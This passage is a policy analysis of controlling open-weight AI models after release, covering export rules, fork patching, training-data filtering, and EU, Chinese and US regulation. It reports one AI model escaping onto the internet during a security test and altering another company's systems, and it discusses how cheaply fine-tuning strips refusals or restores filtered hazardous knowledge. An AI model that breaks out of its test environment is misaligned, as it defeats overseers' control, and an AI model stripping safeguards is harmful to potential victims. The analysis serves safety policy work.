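Sanctions on Moonshot would probably force Hugging Face, as an American company, to close Moonshot's account. It is less clear whether Hugging Face would also have to delete copies of K3 that other people had uploaded. The Treasury's statement on Tornado Cash suggests that it would not, but that statement concerned source code, which people can read and teach from more easily than a file of weights. The Linux Foundation says OFAC has given no clear guidance on how sanctions apply to open-source work.

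Beijing could order ModelScope to delete a model and order its Chinese developer to take it off Hugging Face. This would matter most inside China, where users usually need a workaround to reach Hugging Face. Foreigners who had already downloaded the model could upload it again. A dangerous model would be hard to find on both sites only if both companies, or both governments, wanted it gone. Either government could ask the other for help removing a model through the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September.

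### How much memory a copy needs

A person who has the weights also needs a computer with enough memory to hold them. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of K3, takes up 1.4 terabytes when compressed to 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter. Nvidia's H200, a chip for data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten of them would hold the model but leave only 10 gigabytes for working memory, which the model needs to keep track of the text it is processing. K3's actual download is 1.56 terabytes and would need twelve H200s.

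These chips usually come in servers of eight, so a company would probably use two servers, or sixteen chips. If each chip rented for $3 an hour, that would cost $48 an hour, or about $420,000 for a year of continuous use. A hospital group could afford to run the model all year, and a criminal gang could afford to run it for a weekend. A user could spend less by keeping the weights in ordinary computer memory, which is far cheaper, but the model would run much more slowly.

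A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed in the same way, takes up 3.5 gigabytes and fits on a laptop.

Changing a large model can take much more memory than running it. A common way to fine-tune all the weights uses about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer must also store each weight's recent adjustments. For 2.8 trillion parameters, that comes to 44.8 terabytes, or at least 318 of the same chips. But someone who trains only an adapter can leave the main weights compressed and needs little more memory than it takes to run the model. A limit on large clusters of chips would therefore stop few people from altering K3.

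### The November rule on rented chips

Since November 2023 American rules have required a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion framework, and some exporters may have concluded that the older requirement no longer applied either. Quartz (2026) reports questions about whether Chinese companies then obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS (2026) told exporters on 31 May that they still needed licences for such sales.

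That requirement applied to Chinese companies that acquired chips, but a Chinese developer could also rent chips in a data centre abroad and train its models over the internet. In January 2026 the Bureau began considering sales of chips as powerful as the H200 to China case by case, if sellers met requirements including safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Meanwhile, Congress was showing more interest in restricting remote access altogether. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the two developments as mixed signals about what the United States wanted.

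The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains. Because the licence applies to the chips, the Bureau can restrict the renting of computing power without abandoning its 2009 advice that supplying computing capacity over the internet isn't an export.

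Unnamed sources cited by The Business Times say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. The delay could be shorter if the Bureau grants some licences or Moonshot finds more Chinese chips than it expects. The company also has an interest in how people judge the rule, although it's hard to say whether it would rather look vulnerable or unaffected. Still, the claim is plausible, since developers need many chips both to train a new model and to run the experiments beforehand.

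A delay of that length would allow some time for repairs but would not affect the copies of K3 already in use. The rule could also make open release more attractive. Moonshot turned away customers in July because it lacked computing capacity, and a developer in that position can publish its model's weights so that other companies can host it.

### Khawam's chokepoints

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that although developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage of production or supply that many people depend on and few companies control. A government can use one only if it has power over those companies and the people it wants to influence have no good substitute.

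Advanced training chips fit this description better than anything else open-weight developers depend on. Few companies can make them, and a developer needs more of them for every new generation of models. The experience of Huawei and Baikal supports Khawam, because both companies kept their software but were badly hurt when they lost access to TSMC. Model-hosting sites are a much weaker chokepoint, since one downloaded copy of a model can replace the hosted one. The Linux project falls somewhere between, because a Russian company can fork the kernel in an afternoon but would struggle to replace the thousands of people who maintain it.

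Just Security questions whether older assumptions about where the chokepoints lie are still useful to policymakers. One reason to doubt them is that the memory needed to run a model with roughly the same performance fell by more than four fifths in less than five months of 2024. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released that July, has 405 billion parameters. At 4 bits, they take up 202.5 gigabytes and need two H200 chips. In December, Meta released Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters and, according to Meta, performs about as well. At 4 bits, it takes up 35 gigabytes, which fits on an expensive laptop.

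Small models have less room to store facts, so one that matches a large model at reasoning may still know much less about an obscure subject. But Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that capable models that run on a personal device are already available. Hedlin also cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. If a closed model's skill reaches a large open model within seven months and a laptop a year or two after that, control over chips can delay widespread access to that skill but can't prevent it.

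More efficient training methods would let a developer with restricted access to chips do more with those it can get, but competitors with more chips can use the same methods. The restricted developer would therefore tend to stay behind even as its models improved. That may satisfy officials who want the United States to lead, but a model can be dangerous even if it isn't the most capable.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes dropping export controls that don't achieve their aims and focusing instead on the firms that provide access to models. This makes sense for a model the size of K3, because most people don't have the sixteen data-centre chips needed to run it. They use it through a host, which can see their requests and refuse some of them. Some of those hosts will be Chinese. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) argues that China is giving weights away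 to sell the products and services around them, so that customers come to depend on the sellers. If that works, Beijing will have a chokepoint of its own, much as Google's services gave Washington one over Huawei.

The American chip rules described here apply regardless of what safeguards a model has. They restrict Chinese companies, so they don't cover someone in Ohio who rents sixteen chips to run an altered K3. A government could ask cloud companies to look for dangerous uses, but a company that only rents out a machine usually can't tell which model is running on it without inspecting the customer's files.

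Even so, a shortage of chips limits how much anyone can do with a model at once. A gang attacking thousands of hospitals simultaneously would need far more computing power than one slow copy of a model uses, and a cloud company would be more likely to notice. The shortage gives little protection against a single dangerous answer, such as a working method for making a biological weapon, because one slow copy is enough to produce it.

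## Safeguards and fixes after the weights are copied

If one slow copy of a model is enough to produce a dangerous answer, it matters whether the model would give that answer. The developer partly determines this before release by choosing what the model learns and what to train it to refuse. Any safeguard that survives copying and further training works in every country, without a court or regulator to enforce it. Software offers an encouraging precedent, because people who fork a program often keep taking security fixes from the original project even though nobody can make them.

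### Why software forks go back for patches

People keep finding security flaws in old code. When a project's maintainers publish a fix, or patch, attackers can compare the code before and after it to work out where the flaw was. A fork that still has the flaw is then in more danger. Its maintainers can easily copy the patch if their code still resembles the original, but may have to write their own if they have changed that part. This gives them a reason to keep their code close to the original.

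Neovim, a fork of the text editor Vim, began taking Vim's patches two months after it started. *Automating Zero-Shot Patch Porting for Hard Forks* (2024) found that Neovim's developers have copied over 76 percent of Vim's security patches. The median delay for the 134 they copied was 37 days, and more than a quarter took over three months. Other forks do worse. *Mind the Gap* (2026) checked 153 security-related cases by hand and confirmed 83 potential vulnerabilities that already had a fix.

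A fix to the Linux kernel usually passes through Google's version of the kernel and then a chip maker's version before it reaches an Android phone maker. *An Investigation of the Android Kernel Patch Ecosystem* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) followed 402 kernel flaws that Google announced between August 2015 and May 2019, and looked for the patches in 701 kernels from 26 phone models of eight brands. More than half of the patches for flaws that came from Linux took at least 200 days to reach phones, and 10 to 30 percent took over a year.

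Many of these delays happened because companies didn't know which upstream changes fixed security flaws. A company that merges every change from upstream gets the fixes without having to recognise them. But a company that has heavily customised its copy runs into conflicts when it merges, so it may merge less often.

A later study, *50 Shades of Support* (Acar, Tuncay and colleagues, 2024), used about 367,000 update records for 599 devices from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google. Updates arrived after about 24 days on devices with monthly support, 41 days with quarterly support and 63 days with twice-yearly support. These delays are much shorter than those in Zhang's study because they cover only the last stage, after Google has announced the patches. Makers also stop supporting old phones, and by one estimate more than a billion Android devices no longer received security patches in 2020.

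Linux fixes are still slow to reach phones. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) found a median of 181 days between a Linux fix and its arrival on Google's own Pixel phones, though it could measure only eight cases. It also warns that AI now shortens the time an attacker needs to turn a published fix into an exploit, so a six-month delay is more dangerous than it used to be.

An upstream project has some power over forks that need its patches, much as Google had power over phone makers that needed the Play Store. In 2025 Google changed its update schedule to help phone makers that struggled to issue patches every month, as Android Authority explained. Google also stopped publishing source code for security updates monthly and now does so only quarterly. According to heise online's *Bad news for custom ROMs*, the volunteers who make independent versions of Android can therefore no longer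 deliver monthly fixes. They can keep their forks, but their users wait longer for protection.

### Why a model's holder can skip the update

The program that runs an open-weight model needs security patches like any other program, but users can install them without changing the weights. The weights will keep working as they did when they were downloaded.

The two kinds of fix also protect different people. A security patch protects the phone's owner. If Moonshot corrected Kimi K3 so that it refused to help with a chemical weapon, the correction would protect strangers, and the person running the model might see it as a loss. That person would lack the self-interest that brings Neovim's developers back to Vim for fixes.

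Some improvements benefit holders of the weights. Moonshot reports that its newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, made false claims in 8.3 percent of cases on its own stress test, down from 23.4 percent for K3. A company that switches to the new model for its accuracy also gets any safety changes in it. Upstream developers can spread safeguards by bundling them with better performance, as long as the safeguards don't make the model much less useful.

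Switching takes more work for someone who has modified the old model. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes K3 to summarise patients' notes, and Moonshot then releases a corrected base model. A software patch might change only three lines, which a programmer could copy into a fork, but training a model can change billions of weights, and nobody can pick out the few that need correcting. The hospital would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new model and test the result again. An adapter trained for the old weights might also work badly with the new ones.

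Moonshot could publish the difference between the old and corrected weights, and the hospital could add that difference to its own version. This might work if the hospital's changes were small, but the hospital would have to test whether the correction had taken effect and whether the summaries were still accurate.

Repeating this for each of Qwen's 170,000 derivatives would take a lot of work, and the makers of many small ones have probably stopped maintaining them. Most models on Hugging Face don't name their parent, so some users wouldn't know that a correction applied to their model.

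The developer also can't recall the faulty version, as Microsoft found with WizardLM-2. A phone maker can't collect every faulty phone either, but it can send most of them an update, which Moonshot can't do for the copies of K3.

### Outside filters and trained refusals

A company that hosts a model can run a second program that checks users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks the dangerous ones. The weights don't contain this program, so someone who downloads the model gets the protection only by installing a similar filter, which they can remove at any time.

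Trained refusals are copied along with the weights, but they usually leave the underlying knowledge in place, so further training can remove them without teaching the model anything new. Developers have also tried "unlearning", or training a finished model to lose specific knowledge, but this has often hidden the knowledge instead of erasing it.

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, points to thousands of models on Hugging Face whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. Hundreds of them are modified versions of gpt-oss, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025.

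Safeguards can also disappear by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through small, seemingly harmless changes that standard tests often failed to detect. The hospital's model could end up refusing less than K3 did, even though the hospital trained it only on patients' notes.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to account for people deliberately removing its safeguards. It delayed the release, trained a version for malicious tasks under controlled conditions and tested what that version could do. It concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than others already available. This is a better test than counting how often the original model refuses, because it measures what a hostile fork might do. But the result depends on how skilfully OpenAI's staff imitated an attacker and on how dangerous the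 other available models were.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals won't reveal dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They removed documents about hazardous biology from the training data of some models and left another model's data unfiltered.

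Their filter first searched each document for terms from a list. In one version, a small AI model then checked the documents that contained at least two of those terms. A stricter version removed all such documents, which came to 8.42 percent of the main training set. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. To test the models safely, the researchers asked them questions about related biology that isn't itself dangerous. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than the unfiltered one, but about as well on tests of general knowledge.

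The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training, each a small adjustment of the weights, on about 300 million tokens of text. That was more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had withstood.

When the researchers trained the filtered models on unrelated encyclopaedia text, the models gained no knowledge of the biology. The same training quickly disabled safeguards that had been added after a model was first trained. This may be the most useful result for ordinary forks, because most people who fine-tune a model aren't trying to make it dangerous. The hospital could weaken K3's refusals without meaning to, but it would be unlikely to teach the model about biological weapons by accident.

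The protection is much weaker against someone who means to undo it. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens "is not a very large amount", and it is only about one part in 1,800 of the 550 billion tokens they trained the models on. Anyone able to run 100 steps of training can probably run several thousand. The researchers expect suitable text to be harder to get than computing power. They note that the collection they used, together with its test questions and companion sets on other subjects, reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, but they don't know how good such a collection would have to be.

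The filtered models could also use dangerous information given to them, for example through a web search. A person who can find that information through a search gains less from the model, although the model could still explain a difficult passage. Combining the filter with a safeguard added after training helped limit the models' ability to use supplied information, but no combination withstood every attack.

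Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for changing behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small part of its training data. When other researchers removed toxic text from the data, the resulting models didn't reliably resist producing it. Filtering would therefore be a poor way to teach a model to be polite or to refuse harmful requests.

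The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small, and weaker than other open models of their size. K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, so the results may not apply to it.

### The evidence from 2026

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) supported the main finding in experiments that used medical text as a harmless substitute. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the removal of whole documents took 1.5 times as much further training as undoing an unlearning method. When only the relevant words and word fragments had been removed, it took 13 times as much. Filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size. The 1.5-fold figure is far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, so the benefit evidently depends on the subject, the filtering method and the safeguard used for comparison.

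O'Brien and colleagues tried to improve on filtering by adding false documents about biology, but found no convincing benefit. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success by suppressing medical knowledge throughout the main training, in addition to filtering. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as one that had only been filtered. Stronger suppression made the model lose some of the knowledge they wanted to keep, though this trade-off improved in larger models.

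The results are less encouraging for models that work with proteins. These tend to be much smaller than chatbots, and their developers usually publish the weights. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), a team that included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, trained such models with and without proteins from viruses. They report that filtering out these proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left their other work almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters, but for some families of viruses the filter made hardly any difference.

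Restoring the lost ability in the largest model cost at most about $80 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if suitable text were available, so computing costs alone will stop very few people. The filter protects best when the missing information is hard to obtain, whereas the protein team already had all the data it had removed.

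*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic challenge. The same model can be expressed in different sets of weights that give identical answers but respond differently to further training. Rosati and colleagues tested this by briefly training the models from *Deep Ignorance* on biology questions. As released, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one, answering 58.5 percent of the training questions correctly against 68.9 percent. With an equivalent set of weights, the filtered model reached 69.3 percent. Rosati and colleagues could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

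They conclude that filtering may offer little or no resistance to tampering. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that the number of training steps is an unreliable measure of how much a model is missing. On questions outside the training set, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0 percent and the unfiltered one 60.0 percent, but with three runs of each, the gap could be chance. The training was also short, at 293 steps compared with 10,000 in the original study. Still, an attacker can choose whichever form is learned fastest, so a developer that reports resistance in only one form is probably overstating it. The same objection applies to the results in *DETER*, which also depend on how much further training a model needed.

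### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot used a form of filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the largest open models. When it introduced the model in October 2026, it announced that it had reduced the model's ability to attack computer systems, as reported in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do.

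Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores from Moonshot's own test, in which a model tries to exploit real software flaws. K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks, the released version of the new model solved 81 percent, and a version trained with the material Moonshot removed solved 90.5 percent. The released version therefore kept 47.7 of the 57.2 points that the other version gained over K3, or more than four fifths.

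The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. That might save some targets, but an attacker with many to choose from can move on to the next one. A company that replaces K3 with K3.1 Pro to get fewer false claims also gets a model far better at hacking.

Filtering may have achieved less here than in *Deep Ignorance* because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Finding and repairing a flaw in a program takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it. Moonshot wanted a strong programming model (K3.1 Pro came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test), so it couldn't remove everything useful to a hacker. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and leaving material out of the later training wouldn't erase what K3 had already learned.

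Moonshot did achieve its more modest aim. By its own count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so K3.1 Pro didn't set a new record for open models, as the uncut version would have. But anyone who wants more hacking ability can download DeepSeek's model instead. The scores also don't measure how easily somebody could train the missing skill back into K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, gave up some of K3.1 Pro's ability for the sake of safety, and everyone who downloads the model gets the reduced version. No American official had to enforce anything against them. Legal controls on copies have rarely achieved that much, but this safeguard depended on Moonshot's decision, and the company may decide differently next time.

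### Removing a norm the forker thinks harmful

In early 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, forked DeepSeek R1 to counter its political censorship, a goal many people would approve of. R1 avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, or gave the government's view of them. eWeek quotes Perplexity's staff as saying they couldn't use R1's reasoning abilities without first dealing with its bias and censorship. The company trained the model further, named the result R1 1776 after the year of American independence, and published the weights.

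Perplexity tested the new model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human reviewers and other AI models judged how often it evaded a question or gave an overly sanitised answer. *R1 1776*, Perplexity's model card, reports that the model is now fully "uncensored" and reasons as well as before. The test can show that the model stopped avoiding these subjects, but it can't support the card's other claim that the answers are "unbiased".

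Developers in China must pass a content review, so to a Chinese regulator, R1's refusals to discuss these subjects were part of what made it fit for release. Perplexity removed them, which was lawful because DeepSeek had published R1 under the MIT licence. Someone who wants help with a weapon can use the same freedom to remove R1's refusal to give it. There are good moral reasons to treat the two cases differently, but nothing in the weights would allow one change and prevent the other. A method that made every refusal permanent would also have made DeepSeek's censorship permanent.

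A government could also use data filtering for censorship, by making developers leave out documents about events it wants people to forget. If R1 had been trained on data filtered this way, Perplexity would have had to teach it the missing history as well as stop it from avoiding the subject. But Perplexity could have found that history in foreign newspapers and encyclopaedias. Reliable instructions for making a biological weapon are much harder to find, so a filter that removes them should be harder to undo.

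## Legal duties on those who modify, import or deploy a model

A government that has no power over a foreign fork can still regulate the companies that sell it, build it into products or run it for customers in that government's own country. Chinese regulators, for example, could not stop Perplexity from removing the censorship in DeepSeek's model, but they can stop companies from offering the modified model to the public in China. The European Union has the most detailed rules of this kind, for both software and AI models.

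### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most products containing software that companies sell in the EU, including products built on open-source code. Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer, which must check the components it uses, including free ones, and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. A router maker that finds a flaw in the Linux kernel must report it to the kernel's maintainers and share any fix it has written.

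The Act places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", organisations that give lasting support to open-source projects meant for commercial use. A steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the authorities can't fine it. Volunteers who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the Act.

The Act entered into force in December 2024 but applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to alert the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that breaks the main requirements can then be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

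An importer must check that the foreign manufacturer has met the requirements. An importer that sells the product under its own name or substantially modifies it takes on the manufacturer's duties. As a result, when a foreign fork is sold in Europe, someone a European court can reach is usually responsible for it. The Act also gives phone makers a legal reason to pass on kernel fixes more quickly.

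The Act does much less about dangerous models, because its purpose is to protect products and their users from attackers. A chatbot app that let strangers read its users' conversations would have the kind of flaw the Act covers, but a model that writes malicious software when its owner asks probably would not.

### What the AI Act asks of open models

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed four main duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers must keep a technical file for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. These duties also apply to foreign developers who offer a model in the EU, which can include putting it on a public download site.

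Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties. Those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, and must license the model so that people can use, change and redistribute it freely.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer can lose the exemption by charging for the model or by requiring a separate agreement for some commercial uses or for products with many users. Kimi K3's licence requires such an agreement from large hosts, so K3 probably doesn't qualify. The guidelines do allow a developer to restrict dangerous uses through reasonable licence terms and keep the exemption.

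A model that poses "systemic risk" also loses the exemption, whatever its licence. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the abandoned American rule and in China's draft. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any serious risks and report serious incidents.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025, such as DeepSeek R1, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, but the developer could remove it only from its own service and accounts. Collecting a fine from a company with no European office or assets would also be difficult.

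The guidelines partly address that problem by shifting responsibility from the foreign developer to a European company. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its release and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider, the Act's term for whoever must meet the developer's duties.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

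Someone who modifies a model can become its provider. Under the Commission's guideline, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. For example, it might add details of its own training data to the existing documentation.

The 2.8-trillion-parameter model in the export example took 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train on 40 trillion tokens, which puts it above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of patients' notes. At the same 6 × 10^11 operations per token, that takes 6 × 10^20 operations, or one forty-thousandth of the original training. To become a provider, the hospital would have to use more than a third of the original training compute, or 8 × 10^24 operations, which would mean training on more than 13 trillion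 tokens.

If the hospital can't find out how much computing it took to train the original model, it can use a third of the systemic-risk threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. It would still have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to reach that figure.

The guideline spares small companies from paperwork for minor changes, which seems to be its purpose. But its threshold is based on how much computation a modification uses rather than how dangerous the result is. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore missing biological knowledge with about 300 million tokens. On the example model, that much training would take 1.8 × 10^20 operations, less than the hospital used. Someone could remove every refusal from a model and publish the result while staying far below the one-third threshold. Almost none of Qwen's 170,000 derivatives can have needed enough training to reach it. The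 guideline is more likely to affect a company that does extensive further training to build a commercial product, as Cursor did with Kimi.

The hospital may have other duties because of how it uses the model. The AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. A company that adapts a general model for one of these purposes becomes the provider of a high-risk system, however little it trained the model. It must then test the system's accuracy, keep records and let people oversee the system's decisions.

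These rules were due to start in August 2026, but in May the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models.

### Public services in China

China regulates the service offered to the public, regardless of who made the model. The government's interim measures on generative AI have applied since August 2023 to anyone who uses the technology to provide text, images or other content to people in mainland China. The provider is responsible for that content as if it had produced it. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. If a foreign service breaks the rules, regulators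 can have it blocked.

A technical standard from February 2024 explains how a provider should test its model before applying. The provider must prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The provider must also prepare questions that the model should not refuse, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those.

These rules apply however much computing a modification took. A company that wanted to offer Perplexity's R1 1776 to the public would have to put the altered model through the review, which the model would almost certainly fail. The same change could easily fall outside the European guideline, because Perplexity needed far less computing to make it than DeepSeek had needed to train the original.

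China's review mainly concerns a model's output. Webster describes China's rules for AI services hosted in the country as unusually well developed, especially on political censorship and monitoring. A model could pass a test of forbidden political questions and still be very good at breaking into computers. The measures also don't cover companies or universities that use a model internally without offering it to the public, though other Chinese laws apply to such internal use.

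### Bans and buying rules in the United States

The United States has no general ban on Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026, days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, officials were considering regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and security warnings, which would discourage companies from using Chinese models without forbidding it. More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights.

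By November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a milder plan, in which American companies that use Chinese models would have to say so on their websites. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, calls this a "name and shame" campaign. It cites Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Qwen. Airbnb replied that it mostly uses American models and runs the few Chinese ones only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate.

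Running a Chinese model through an American provider keeps the data away from the model's developer but doesn't change how the model behaves. Disclosing that a company uses Qwen wouldn't change how it behaves either. Customers would learn where the model came from, but not whether the company had tested it or kept its safeguards.

The limits that have been adopted apply to what the government buys and uses. Some Pentagon agencies and states had restricted DeepSeek by February 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The annual defence act that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 then banned the Defense Department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek and its parent company, High Flyer. The ban also covers systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research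 Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The law firm Freshfields explains that it extends to contractors while they work for defence or intelligence agencies. An earlier act had placed much the same limits on Huawei's equipment.

The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. It signed the order in July 2026 and published it on 20 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order doesn't cover national security systems. It doesn't cover private computers either, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*,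 and agencies may struggle to find every product that contains DeepSeek.

Congress is considering broader limits. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop the whole federal government from buying Chinese models or software that depends on them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) also describes section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence act for 2027, which would require the Defense Department to stop using models from ten named companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. The ban would include models "substantially derived" from those companies' models by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), section 1651 was only in a Senate committee's version of the act in mid-October, while the full House had passed its own version.

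Section 1651 would apply to a fork because of the model it was built from, however it had been changed. An American company could replace Qwen's safeguards with better ones and still be unable to sell the result to the Pentagon, but if it removed the safeguards from an American open model, this section would not stop the sale. Restricting forks by origin makes sense if the worry is dependence on Chinese suppliers, or a hidden flaw or bias that survives fine-tuning, but it is a poor way to keep dangerous models out of use.

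Enforcing the rule would also require knowing which earlier models each model was derived from. Researchers can often identify a model's parent from its weights, but a contractor that only uses a model through another company's service doesn't have the weights. Distillation is harder to trace because the new model may share no weights with the old one. The government has already had trouble with its own suppliers. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

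Government buying rules can still influence private companies. A software firm that sells to both banks and federal agencies may drop a Chinese model from its product entirely rather than maintain two versions. Experts made a similar prediction in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026). But in October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, were all Chinese, so any such effect had not yet outweighed their low price there.

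### The American review of new models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine some advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order is voluntary for developers and gives the government no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House showed the details to AI companies on 4 August but had not published them by 10 September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

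The framework is known only through people who have seen or heard about it. They told reporters that the review covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and excludes American open-weight models. Xinhua adds that an open model might still be reviewed later if its abilities improved sharply. Chinese open models also appear to be outside the review.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that publishing a model's weights doesn't make it safer. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less thoroughly just because anyone will be able to download it.

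He is right, and the case is stronger than he makes it, because a developer can correct or switch off a closed model after release but can't withdraw published weights. The best argument for the exemption is that open models were less capable than the closed ones under review, so they added less danger. That argument depends on measurements, which the government can make without the developer's permission.

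### The tests of Kimi K3

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had already tested a Chinese open model that summer. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted service and four days before it released the weights.

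One test measured how well models could turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks, with credit for each stage of an attack. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

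In the other test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that takes a human expert around 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. However, the test network had no defenders, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker to find.

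The testers had to switch off the safeguards around the American models to measure their full ability. They reported no such need with K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Removing K3's refusals would therefore help little with this kind of misuse.

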